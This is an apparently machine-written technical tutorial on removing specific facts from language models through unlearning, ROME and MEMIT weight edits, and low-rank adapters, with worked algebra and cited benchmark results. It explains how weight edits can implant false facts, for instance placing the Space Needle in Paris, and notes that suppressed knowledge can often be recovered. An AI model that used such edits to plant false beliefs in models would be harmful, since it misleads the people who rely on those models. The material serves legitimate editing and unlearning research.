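# Removing specific knowledge from language models with model editing and orthogonal low-rank adapters

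## What removing a fact means and how to state the request

Removing specific knowledge from a language model means changing a trained model so that it stops giving one piece of information but still gives all the rest. The demand comes partly from law. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, point to Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets people ask for the deletion of their personal data, and to copyright suits over training texts. Developers also want to withhold hazardous knowledge from public models. Retraining a large model without the material usually costs too much, so researchers look for small changes to the existing model. Model editing computes a change to the weights thought to store the fact. Another approach is to train a small add-on, called an adapter, that keeps the model from stating the fact. Researchers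 often call both "machine unlearning".

The GPT models studied in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) complete "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle". Suppose someone wants to remove this fact.

### Where a model keeps a fact

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, computes the probability of every token that could come next. It turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and revises that vector layer by layer. The vector at a given layer and position is called a hidden state. A weight matrix is a table of numbers, set by training, that turns one vector into another. Each number in the new vector is a weighted sum of the numbers in the old one.

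Every layer of a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward layer, which works on each position separately. Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of the parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write such a layer, leaving out constant terms, as

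$$FF(x) = f(xK^{\top})V$$

Here $x$ is the incoming hidden state, $K$ and $V$ are two weight matrices, and $f$ is a simple function, usually one that turns negative numbers into zeros. The layer compares $x$ with every row of $K$, and a good match gives a large coefficient. Each coefficient scales the corresponding row of $V$, and the layer adds up the scaled rows. On this reading, each row of $K$ is a key that detects a pattern in the text, and each row of $V$ is a value that favours certain next words. The list of coefficients is typically four times as long as the hidden state, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which restates this reading.

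Geva and colleagues tested it on a 16-layer model. They drew 160 keys at random, retrieved the 25 training passages that triggered each key most strongly, and asked graduate students in language processing to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key, such as passages ending in "substitutes" or passages about television shows. The evidence for the values is weaker. In the upper layers, the word a value ranks highest matches the next word of its key's strongest trigger up to 3.5% of the time, which is far above chance (0.0004%) but far too low for a lookup table. A typical input also activates hundreds of keys per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top-ranked word was not the top-ranked word of any single value. So the Space Needle's city is probably not stored in one cell that someone could erase.

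Meng and colleagues use a coarser description, which editing methods build on. They consider only the second matrix, $W$, and treat the whole vector that enters it as the key $k$ and the whole vector that leaves it as the value $v$, so that $Wk \approx v$. The key identifies a subject. For the Space Needle, it is the vector that enters $W$ when the model reads the last token of "Space Needle". The value encodes what the model recalls about that subject. Their experiments suggest that this recall happens in the feed-forward layers in the middle of the network, though they present the storage mechanism as a hypothesis. The value that encodes "in Seattle" also encodes other information about the Space Needle, so a careless change to it can remove that as well.

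In this literature, a fact is a triple of subject, relation and answer, such as (Space Needle, located in the city of, Seattle). The order matters because, as Meng and colleagues report, a model stores "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" separately from "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle", so changing both takes two edits.

### Suppression, erasure and retraining

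The request "Make the model forget where the Space Needle is" can have three different goals. Suppression means that the model no longer answers "Seattle", though the information may still be in its weights. Erasure means that the tests applied cannot recover the answer from the weights or hidden states. Equivalence to retraining means that the changed model behaves like one that was never trained on certain documents.

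Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for equivalence to retraining. Let $D$ be the training data, $F$ the documents to delete, $\Theta'$ the changed model and $\Theta_R$ a model trained from scratch on $D$ without $F$. Training involves chance, so each procedure yields a probability distribution over models, written $\mathcal{L}$. Exact unlearning requires $\mathcal{L}(\Theta') = \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)$. The approximate version requires only

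$$\mathrm{Dist}(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'), \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)) \leq \tau$$

for some stated distance and tolerance $\tau$. One can measure the distance between the weights or between the outputs, but the retrained model stays the yardstick.

Now let $F$ be a single travel guide. A model retrained without it will very likely still answer "Seattle", because plenty of other pages contain that answer. A model equivalent to the retrained one must therefore give the same answer, and one that refuses fails the test. Yoon and colleagues accept this result. They also concede that keeping an answer out of the output is often all an application needs, and that retraining a frontier model as a reference may be infeasible. They object to papers that claim deletion but measure only whether the model withholds the answer. That seems right, and removing a single fact raises a further difficulty. The request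 doesn't specify which documents to exclude from training, so equivalence to retraining has no definite meaning until somebody lists them.

The difference between suppression and erasure matters most for a request of this kind. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) says that erasure should ideally bring the mutual information between the weights and the forget set close to zero, so that the weights reveal almost nothing about the prompts and answers that state the unwanted knowledge. Practical tests can only show that particular attempts to recover an answer failed, so a claim of erasure should always list those attempts. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) adds an intermediate goal, where the internal trace is weaker but partial recovery may still be possible.

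*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) offers a theoretical reason for the gap. It divides the model into a backbone, which produces the hidden states, and a decoder, which turns them into words. Making the decoder insensitive to a fact can push the information visible in the output close to zero, but the information left in the hidden states has a lower bound that depends only on the backbone. This counts against methods that only suppress the output. An edit to a middle layer does change the backbone, so only testing can show how much such an edit removes. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that supposedly erased knowledge remained in the weights and resurfaced after further training, even on unrelated data, though the work has not yet extended this finding to the larger models used in practice.

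Weight edits are meant to erase a fact, while adapters have the more modest aim of suppressing it. Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted from LLMs?*, favour weight edits because they want protection against people who can inspect the weights. However, their own tests often found the answer still there after an edit, and Yoon and colleagues see such edits as overwriting an answer without removing the influence of the data behind it. Ren and colleagues class add-on modules that leave the original parameters frozen as suppression methods, because anyone who detaches the module has the old model back. Neither tool comes with an argument that its result matches a retrained model.

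### Weight edits, adapters and projections

A weight edit replaces a matrix $W$ with $W + \Delta$, where an algorithm computes $\Delta$ for the fact in question. A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, has the form that *MAP* (2025) writes as

$$W \rightarrow W + AB$$

For a matrix $W$ with $n$ rows and $m$ columns, $A$ has $n$ rows and $r$ columns, and $B$ has $r$ rows and $m$ columns. Training adjusts only $A$ and $B$. The rank $r$ limits how many independent directions the change can use. With $r = 8$, $B$ reduces an input of thousands of numbers to eight, and $A$ expands those eight to the size of the output. $B$ normally starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training begins.

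A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 8, $A$ and $B$ have 32,768 each, or 65,536 together, which is about 0.4% of the full count. The original paper, *LoRA* (2021), reports 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 than with ordinary fine-tuning. An operator can keep $A$ and $B$ in a separate file or permanently add their product to $W$, in which case the model runs as fast as before.

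The two tools look alike when written this way. The edit that Meng and colleagues compute for one fact has rank one, like the smallest possible adapter. The tools differ in how their numbers are found (a formula for the edit, many steps of training for the adapter) and in whether the change remains detachable.

Both tools also use the same geometry to protect retained knowledge, which is everything the model should still be able to say after the removal. Suppose each key has only two numbers, and a proposed change adds $a x_1 + b x_2$ to the layer's output for the input $(x_1, x_2)$. The Space Needle has the key $(0.6, 0.8)$. The model should keep its answer about the Eiffel Tower, which has the key $(1, 0)$. The change adds $a$ to the output for the Eiffel Tower, so if $a$ is zero, that output stays the same whatever $b$ is.

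Projection does this for any direction by discarding the part of a proposed change $\Delta$ that acts along the protected key. For a key $k$ of length one, the projection matrix is $P = I - kk^{\top}$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Then $Pk = 0$, so the restricted change $\Delta P$ gives zero on $k$. The Eiffel Tower's key is now in the null space of the restricted change, which is the set of all inputs that the change sends to zero.

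The restricted change can still act on the Space Needle's key, which has a component of 0.8 in the free direction, but it must be 1.25 times as large as the smallest unrestricted change with the same effect. With a key of $(0.995, 0.1)$, almost parallel to the protected one, it would have to be ten times as large, and with a key identical to the protected one, no restricted change would work. If a second key in any other direction were also protected, the two protected keys would span the plane and only the zero change would remain. Real layers have thousands of dimensions and so leave far more room for changes, but the guarantee still covers only the protected keys and their combinations, not inputs that are merely similar.

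### Writing the request

A usable request lists the prompts for which the model's answers should change and a sample of the facts it should keep. A request about the Space Needle might look like this.

| Part of the request | Content |
|---|---|
| Fact | (Space Needle, located in the city of, Seattle) |
| Direct prompt | "The Space Needle is located in the city of" |
| Paraphrases | "The Space Needle is in downtown"; "Which city do I fly to if I want to go up the Space Needle?" |
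| Reverse prompt, a separate fact | "The iconic landmark in Seattle is" |
| Neighbour with the same answer | Pike Place Market is in Seattle |
| Neighbour with the same relation | The Eiffel Tower is in Paris |
| Neighbour with the same subject | The Space Needle is an observation tower |

The request should include paraphrases because a model can stop stating a fact in response to one wording and still state it in response to another. CounterFact, a test collection that Meng and colleagues built from 21,919 false statements for use as edits, supplies two paraphrase prompts with each record. It also supplies ten neighbourhood prompts about other subjects that have the same relation and the same true answer. These show whether the model has simply stopped saying "Seattle" about anything. They do not detect damage to other facts about the original subject, so whoever writes the request has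 to add prompts about the Space Needle's other properties.

The person making the request decides which related facts it covers, and nothing inside the model determines this. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget "Paris is the capital of France" may still state that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. Similarly, if a model must forget that the Space Needle is in Seattle, the request should specify whether it may still say that the Space Needle is in the state of Washington. A user who can ask for the state and then for its largest city has most of the answer. Including the state in the request prevents this but also removes a fact that nobody complained about.

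Requests about an entity are wider still. "Forget Stephen King", another of Yoon and colleagues' examples, could cover his biography, his books, quotations from them, or discussion of the film adaptations. Checking such a request takes many prompts. RWKU, a benchmark with 200 public figures as targets, has a forget set of 2,879 questions, 3,268 fill-in-the-blank items and 6,984 adversarial prompts, according to *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026). That is about 66 prompts per person, compared with three for the single fact in a CounterFact record.

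Before removing a fact, one should check whether the model knows it. Patil and colleagues count a fact as known if the true answer appears in the text the model generates from the prompt. GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, met this criterion for 34% of the CounterFact facts with one-token answers, and for 25% in zsRE, a set of short questions drawn from Wikipedia. They discarded the rest. If they had kept them, about two-thirds of the CounterFact removals would have looked successful even if nothing had been removed. Neighbouring facts need the same check, because an edit can't make the model forget facts it didn't know.

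*Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) expresses the complete request as two conditions on the changed model $f$. On prompts inside the request, $f(x) \neq y$, where $y$ is the true answer. On all other prompts, $f(x) = f_0(x)$, where $f_0$ is the original model. The second condition is strict and clear, but the first rules out the true answer, "Seattle", without specifying what should replace it.

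### What the model should output instead

Li and colleagues turn removal into ordinary editing by making a refusal such as "I don't know" the new answer. They maximise $p(d \mid x)$, the probability of the refusal $d$ given the prompt $x$. Stock refusals worked poorly because the resulting answers could mislead or omit what the user had asked about. They therefore have the model write a refusal for each question in advance that names the subject, such as the Space Needle. Training a model to refuse can also make it abstain on other questions. Ye and colleagues found that models trained this way lost knowledge they were meant to keep, mainly when the test was phrased as a question, as the refusal training had been.

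The same objective also works with a meaningless string as the target. Patil and colleagues tried "dummy", found that it did better than "I don't know", and used it in their main experiments. A user who asks about the Space Needle then gets the answer "dummy", which may be tolerable in a laboratory but shows that the model has been tampered with.

Other researchers minimise the probability of the true answer, $p(y \mid x)$, without naming a replacement. Patil and colleagues call this "Fact Erasure", though lowering an output probability is suppression in the sense used above. The best-known training method of this kind, gradient ascent, reverses the ordinary training update on the forget set. Ren and colleagues describe it as highly sensitive to its settings and apt to damage the model. A variant called negative preference optimisation (NPO) slows that damage. Since the objective specifies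 no new answer, the model outputs whatever it ranked next, which for the Space Needle could be "Portland", "Washington" or a broken sentence.

With a false answer $y^*$, the objective is to maximise $p(y^* \mid x)$, so that the edited model places the Space Needle in Paris, for example. Meng and colleagues use this edit as an illustration because they want to study where models store facts, and a clear change is easy to score. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that the method is a poor way to delete sensitive information, since wrong answers to sensitive questions are undesirable, but they include it for comparison.

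All four targets act on the final output. Patil and colleagues designed another for the layers in between. It relies on the logit lens, a technique that multiplies an intermediate hidden state by the model's output matrix, as if that layer were the last, and so shows which words the model favours at that point. A suppressed "Seattle" can rank high in the middle of the network and vanish only at the end. The remedy is to maximise the average uncertainty over a chosen set of layers $L$:

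$$-\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{\ell \in L}\sum_{y} D^{(\ell)}_y \log D^{(\ell)}_y$$

where $D^{(\ell)}_y$ is the probability of word $y$ at layer $\ell$. The sum is largest when all words are equally likely. This target leaves less of a trace inside the model on the prompts it covers, but paraphrases can still bring the answer back. It also leaves a model in an odd state. As Yoon and colleagues point out, retraining without the data need not make a model uniformly unsure. A model that had never read about the Space Needle's location might guess New York with some confidence.

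The choice of target also affects neighbouring facts. Patil and colleagues tested several targets on GPT-J, using the same editing method and CounterFact facts. Accuracy on neighbouring facts fell by 3.8 points with the "dummy" target, 6.3 with maximum uncertainty, 8.7 with a lowered probability and 9.6 with a false answer. The old answer was also easiest to recover when the target was a false answer, appearing among twenty guesses drawn from the intermediate layers in 99% of cases.

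### The cost of training on false replacements

False answers have still become popular as training targets because they give the model something definite to say without teaching it to refuse. To examine the side effects, Ye and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct to remove what the models know about RWKU's public figures, and compared seven methods. Their main measure, the retain cost, divides the loss of accuracy on retained knowledge by the loss on the forget set. A value of 1 means that the model lost as much accuracy on what it should keep as on what it should drop. They also ran HaluEval, a test for fabricated content, on material unrelated to the people removed.

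| Target and method | Retain cost, Llama / Mistral | Rate free of hallucination, Llama / Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Before removal | – | 0.708 / 0.819 |
| Lower probability: gradient ascent | 0.28 / 0.45 | 0.657 / 0.772 |
| Lower probability: NPO | 0.33 / 0.51 | 0.662 / 0.795 |
| Refusal: plain fine-tuning | 0.44 / 0.50 | 0.851 / 0.764 |
| Refusal: preference training | 0.54 / 0.58 | 0.918 / 0.715 |
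| False answer: plain fine-tuning | 1.30 / 1.60 | 0.382 / 0.706 |
| False answer: preference training | 0.92 / 0.91 | 0.449 / 0.335 |
| False answer: AltPO | 0.61 / 0.71 | 0.454 / 0.566 |

(Preference training rewards the model for preferring one response to another. AltPO is a version that offers several alternative answers.)

Training on false answers does worst on retained knowledge with both models. The size of the gap depends on the method. AltPO on Llama, at 0.61, is close to preference training on refusals, at 0.54. Plain fine-tuning on false passages has the highest ratio partly because it forgot so little (only 0.147 on Mistral), which makes the denominator small. The hallucination results on Llama are stronger evidence against false answers, since all three false-answer methods cut the clean rate from 0.708 to below 0.46. Ye and colleagues attribute this to training on falsehoods,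 which they think teaches the model to fabricate in general. The apparent improvement under refusal on Llama is less reliable, since they suspect that HaluEval's scoring favours models that over-refuse. On Mistral, the refusal methods made hallucination worse too.

Ye and colleagues propose a more specific cause for the damage to retained knowledge. A training set may contain hundreds of passages about one person, and if a model invents each passage independently, the passages contradict each other. Stephen King may be born in Beijing in one passage and in Tokyo in another. Training on contradictory passages pushes the weights in opposing directions. They measured this by comparing the weight changes produced by pairs of passages. Fewer than 10% of the pairs of true passages conflicted, compared with nearly half of the pairs of false ones.

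They then built a set without conflicts. A program extracted a person's attributes from the biography, and a language model replaced them with a consistent false set (a birthplace of Beijing goes with China as the country). The same kind of model then wrote 500 passages, each checked against the false profile. This removed almost all conflicting pairs. In a separate series of runs on Llama with plain fine-tuning, accuracy on the forget set was 0.488 with the unconstrained passages and 0.376 with the consistent ones, while accuracy on retained knowledge was about the same, at 0.572 and 0.566. When 90% of the passages were consistent, forget-set accuracy was still 0.509, but accuracy on retained knowledge was higher, at 0.634. Moving from that mixture to the fully consistent set therefore improved forgetting but reduced retention.

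Consistency therefore fixes part of the problem. Ye and colleagues give no HaluEval result for the conflict-free version, so we don't know whether it also reduces fabrication. The score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, hardly changed (0.510 against 0.513), which is mildly reassuring, but that test doesn't measure fabrication. Avoiding conflict is easy for a single fact like the Space Needle's location, as long as every paraphrase moves it to the same wrong city. Forgetting a person this way requires a whole false biography that is consistent, which someone has to write and check. Requests for refusals or lowered probabilities don't require one.

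## Deleting a fact by editing the weights

The standard way to edit a single fact in a model's weights is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues devised to test their account of where GPT models store facts. The user picks a layer, computes the key that the subject produces there, searches for a value that makes the model output the chosen target, and solves for the weight change that maps the key to that value. The last step is pure algebra, but the others involve choices, and researchers have argued most about which layer to edit.

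### Choosing the layer

Meng and colleagues chose the layer by causal tracing, which runs the model three times on the same prompt. In the clean run, the model receives "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle", and the experimenter saves every hidden state. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens, which obscures most of the information about the subject. The last run keeps the noise but restores one hidden state from the clean run. The indirect effect of that state is how much the probability of "Seattle" rises compared with the corrupted run. A large rise means that the state carries information needed for the answer.

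In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced the same fact and found that noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. Most facts show a smaller drop. Meng and colleagues measured an average drop of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) completes correctly. Restoring the hidden state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring the outputs of ten neighbouring feed-forward layers at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and doing the same with attention outputs recovered 1.6. Restoring a single feed-forward output had almost no effect, so the information seems to build up over several layers.

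Individual facts can deviate from these averages. When the model recalled who makes Windows Media Player, the token "Windows" mattered most, and the end of the name hardly mattered. ROME always edits at the last token of the subject, so for a name like this it edits at a position that showed little effect in the trace.

For GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues chose layer 18, the centre of the feed-forward effect. They also tried ROME at other layers and tokens, but edits carried over to paraphrases best at layer 18 and the last subject token. They took this as evidence that they had understood where the model stores facts.

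Hase and colleagues tested that inference fact by fact. They traced 652 facts stored in GPT-J and located many of these outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and its successor MEMIT make their changes, including some in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20. If a trace shows where to edit, edits should work better at layers where the trace of that fact is strong. They edited each fact at nine layers and compared the success of each edit with the strength of the trace at that layer. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the default for ROME in GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. In a regression, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the trace raised this to 94.8%.

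Much of the variance behind the 94.7% figure probably comes from failures at the last layer, because ROME's average success was above 96% at every other layer tested. That left little for a trace to predict. But the result also held when edits were scored on paraphrases and neighbouring prompts, and in tests with GPT-2 XL or the zsRE questions. It also held for edits that lower the probability of the true answer, which is the case closest to removal. Across five kinds of edit and four editing methods, tracing never explained more than 3.2% of the variance beyond what the layer explained. Tracing results and edit success were most clearly related in an artificial task that copied the set-up of causal tracing, including its noise.

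Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can succeed at a layer where the fact doesn't seem to be stored because a change at one layer can override information that the model gathers at others. They hypothesize that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They did not test this, and they note that it would be surprising, since later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones. If the hypothesis is right, an edit can override the stored answer and still leave it in the weights, so a successful edit is not evidence that the fact was erased.

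Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced MEMIT in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*. They found that edits to late feed-forward layers did considerably worse than edits to the layers that tracing picked out, and concluded instead that the causal analysis matters. Both findings can be true, because the MEMIT experiment compares regions of the network, averaged over many facts, while Hase and colleagues ask whether the trace of one fact shows where to edit that fact. Averaged traces can identify a region where edits work even if individual traces don't show where to edit within it.

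It therefore makes sense to edit the same layer or range of layers for every fact in a given model, and to choose it by trying candidates on a sample of facts. The trial should score paraphrases and neighbouring facts as well as the direct prompt, because edits to nearly every layer succeed on the direct prompt. Tracing each fact separately isn't worth the trouble. Even in the task most favourable to tracing, Hase and colleagues would ignore the traces and always edit an early-to-middle layer. They tested only two models, with at most six billion parameters, and only short English prompts, so a user with a larger model should repeat the trial.

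### Computing the key and the value

The key $k_*$, the input to the second feed-forward matrix $W$, varies with the words that come before the subject, so Meng and colleagues average it over several random prefixes $x_j$:

$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

Here $s$ is the subject, "Space Needle", and $k(\cdot)$ is the vector read at its last token. They used 20 prefixes of five or ten tokens. Their combined score averages success on the direct prompt, paraphrases and neighbours. Without prefixes, this score fell from 89.2 to 86.1 for GPT-2 XL.

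The relation appears nowhere in this formula and comes in only with the value. To find the value, the user replaces the feed-forward output at the last subject token with a trial vector $z$, lets the rest of the model run as usual, and adjusts $z$ by gradient descent to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log P_z(o_* \mid x_j + p) \;+\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p')\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

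The left-hand term is small when the model gives the new answer $o_*$ to the prompt $p$, "The Space Needle is located in the city of". The right-hand term uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, to compare the model's predictions with and without the trial vector on another prompt $p'$, "Space Needle is a". The divergence is zero when the predictions agree and grows as they differ. The result, after at most 20 steps, is the vector $v_*$, and the model's weights have not yet changed.

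The choice of target affects this step. If the target is a refusal or a dummy string, $o_*$ is that text. To lower the probability of "Seattle" without naming a replacement, the user drops $o_*$ and looks for a vector that minimizes $\log P_z(\text{Seattle})$. The remaining steps are the same for every target.

The right-hand term does little to protect the subject's other properties because it uses only one prompt. Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to name Microsoft as the developer of *Sonic Drift 2*, a Sega video game. One text the edited model generated said that Microsoft had used *Sonic Drift 2* for years as a standard for Microsoft Office. They call this essence drift and saw less of it in GPT-J.

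### Solving for the weight change

Let the columns of $K$ be the keys the layer already handles, and the columns of $V$ the matching values. Meng and colleagues assume that training has made $W$ the best linear map from one to the other, so that it minimises the squared error $\|WK - V\|^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$WKK^{\top} = VK^{\top}$$

The edited matrix $\hat{W}$ should make this error as small as possible while sending the new key exactly to the new value:

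$$\text{minimise } \|\hat{W}K - V\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

Lagrange's method handles the constraint by adding it to the objective with an unknown vector $\Lambda$ as its weight:

$$L(\hat{W}, \Lambda) = \tfrac{1}{2}\|\hat{W}K - V\|^2 - \Lambda^{\top}(\hat{W}k_* - v_*)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\hat{W}$ to zero gives

$$\hat{W}KK^{\top} = VK^{\top} + \Lambda k_*^{\top}$$

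Subtracting the equation for $W$ removes $V$, which nobody knows. With $C = KK^{\top}$, what remains is $(\hat{W} - W)C = \Lambda k_*^{\top}$. Since $C$ is symmetric, and if it has an inverse,

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}$$

Multiplying both sides by $k_*$ and setting the result equal to $v_*$ gives the missing vector:

$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The numerator is the value the user wants minus the value the layer gives now. The change to the weights is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank one. For any input $x$, it adds the vector $\Lambda$ multiplied by the number $k_*^{\top}C^{-1}x$ to the layer's output, so the input determines only how far the output moves along $\Lambda$.

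The matrix $C$ determines these distances. Because $W$ was already the best fit, the extra error that a change $\Delta$ causes is exactly $\|\Delta K\|^2$, the sum of the squared shifts over all the old keys. ROME picks the change that minimizes this sum. A key that occurs often appears many times in the sum, so shifting its output adds more error.

There is no list of the keys a model produced during training, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, using every kind of token, not just names. Only the proportions within $C$ matter, because multiplying $C$ by a constant doesn't change the formula's result.

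### A worked example

Take a layer whose keys and values have two numbers each, and let $W$ be the identity matrix, so that every value equals its key. The Space Needle now has the key $k_* = (1, 1)$ and therefore the value $(1, 1)$. Suppose that the 1 in the first place tells later layers that it is a tower and the 1 in the second place that it is in Seattle. The edit should keep the tower and drop the city, so $v_* = (1, 0)$. Let

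$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

A sample with four copies of the common key $(1, 0)$ and one copy of the rare key $(0, 1)$ gives this matrix.

The gap is $v_* - Wk_* = (1, 0) - (1, 1) = (0, -1)$. The row vector comes from $C^{-1}k_* = (0.25, 1)$, and its product with $k_*$ is $1.25$. So $\Lambda = (0, -1)/1.25 = (0, -0.8)$, and the change is

$$\Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ -0.8 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ -0.2 & -0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

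The edited layer sends $(1, 1)$ to $(1, 0)$, as intended. It also sends the common key $(1, 0)$ to $(1, -0.2)$, a shift of 0.2, and the rare key $(0, 1)$ to $(0, 0.2)$, a shift of 0.8. If $C$ were the identity matrix, both keys would shift by 0.5, so the covariance has moved most of the damage from the common key to the rare one.

Some damage to the common key always remains. If the common key were $c$ times as frequent as the rare key, it would shift by $1/(1+c)$, or about 0.01 for $c = 100$. Making this shift exactly zero requires a null-space constraint, but the rare key would then shift by 1.

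Frequency also doesn't protect keys that resemble the edited one. The key $(1, 0.9)$ shifts by $0.8 \times (0.25 + 0.9) = 0.92$, almost as far as the Space Needle's key, which shifts by 1. Pike Place Market may have such a key, since it is another Seattle landmark and few sentences in a general sample mention it. Meng and colleagues chose CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts because they expected such subjects to have similar vectors and so to be affected most by a linear edit.

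### Editing many facts at once

ROME edits one fact at a time, but a removal request may cover hundreds. When Meng and colleagues applied ROME repeatedly to GPT-J in the MEMIT experiments, it worked well for ten facts but was already deteriorating at 32. MEMIT instead computes a joint change for all the facts.

Let the columns of $K_1$ be the keys of the facts to edit and the columns of $V_1$ their new values. MEMIT minimises the squared error on old and new pairs together:

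$$\|\hat{W}K - V\|^2 + \|\hat{W}K_1 - V_1\|^2$$

The same steps as before, without the constraint, lead to

$$\Delta = RK_1^{\top}\,(C + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}, \qquad R = V_1 - WK_1$$

where $R$ collects the gaps between the new values and the current ones. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes the two methods as versions of a single objective, to preserve old associations and memorise new ones. ROME demands that the new pair fit exactly, while MEMIT only counts a poor fit as an error, and this relaxation is what allows a closed formula for a whole batch.

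The looser requirement shows in the worked example. With the same numbers, MEMIT's formula gives

$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ -0.11 & -0.44 \end{pmatrix}$$

This is ROME's change multiplied by 5/9. The Space Needle's value moves from $(1, 1)$ to $(1, 0.44)$, a little over half the way, and the common and rare keys shift by 0.11 and 0.44. For a single fact, MEMIT's change at one layer always points in the same direction as ROME's and is smaller. How much smaller depends on the overall size of $C$, which doesn't affect ROME's change.

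The user sets that size with a factor $\lambda$, which multiplies the average of $kk^{\top}$ over the sample. A larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to what the model already does. In tests on GPT-J, raising $\lambda$ improved specificity and fluency but made edits less effective, and the combined score was highest with $\lambda$ near 10,000. The best value differs between models. Meng and colleagues used 15,000 for GPT-J and 20,000 for the larger GPT-NeoX, while *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) used 4,000 for a LLaMA model.

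MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, which in GPT-J are layers 3 to 8, counting from zero. One reason is that tracing had suggested that all of these feed-forward layers help recall facts. Each layer adds its output to the hidden state, so each can supply part of a new value. The other reason is that earlier work had found edits more robust when the changes to the weights are small. If six layers each make one-sixth of a change, the sum of the squared changes is one-sixth of what it would be if a single layer made the whole change, assuming that the layers respond alike.

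The procedure begins at the top of the range. For each fact, a search like the one for $v_*$ finds a hidden state $z$ for layer 8, at the last subject token, that makes the model give the target. The gap between $z$ and the present hidden state $h$ is what the six layers have to supply together. Layer $l$ receives the share

$$r^{l} = \frac{z - h}{8 - l + 1}$$

The update to layer 3 is thus meant to close one-sixth of the gap. The algorithm then runs the model again and measures the remaining gap, because changing layer 3 alters the inputs of every later layer. The update to layer 4 is meant to close one-fifth of what remains, layer 5 a quarter, and so on until layer 8, which is meant to close all of it. If every update closed exactly its share, all six layers would contribute equally. Each update falls somewhat short, so the later layers have more of the gap to close. When Meng and colleagues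 varied the number of layers, using more of them improved the edits on the direct prompt, on paraphrases and on neighbouring facts.

The table gives results for GPT-J on CounterFact, where every edit replaces a true answer with a false one. The scores for the direct prompt and the paraphrases are the percentage of cases in which the model assigns the new answer a higher probability than the true one, and the score for neighbours is the percentage in which the true answer still has the higher probability.

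| Method | Edits to one model | Direct prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0 | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 1 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change | 1 | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| ROME | 1 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |
| ROME, one fact after another | 10,000 | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| MEMIT, one batch | 10,000 | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

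Fine-tuning either damages neighbours or fails on paraphrases. ROME does well on both, but a single edit still lowers the score on neighbours by about four points, as one would expect from the worked example. MEMIT lowers it by about ten points after 10,000 edits, which is a small drop for so many edits, but its edits carry over to paraphrases less reliably. Even for small batches, ROME did better on paraphrases, which Meng and colleagues attribute to its exact constraint. This favours ROME for a single removal. MEMIT's advantage also depends on having all the requests at once. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that scores on neighbours keep falling when MEMIT makes its edits one at a time.

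The formula also implies a problem with requests to forget a whole person. All facts about Stephen King share one key, because the key depends only on the subject. If a batch assigns different new values to that key, one for his birthplace and another for his books, the layer can't output both. The least-squares solution moves towards their average, so each removal may be incomplete. The experiments above don't test this case, because CounterFact has about as many subjects as records.

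### Subtracting a component instead of writing an answer

ROME and MEMIT always replace a fact with a new value. Even making the model refuse requires a search for a value that produces the refusal. *AI Engram* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead computes the part of a weight matrix that responds to the unwanted material and subtracts it. The word "engram" comes from neuroscience, where it means the physical trace of a memory.

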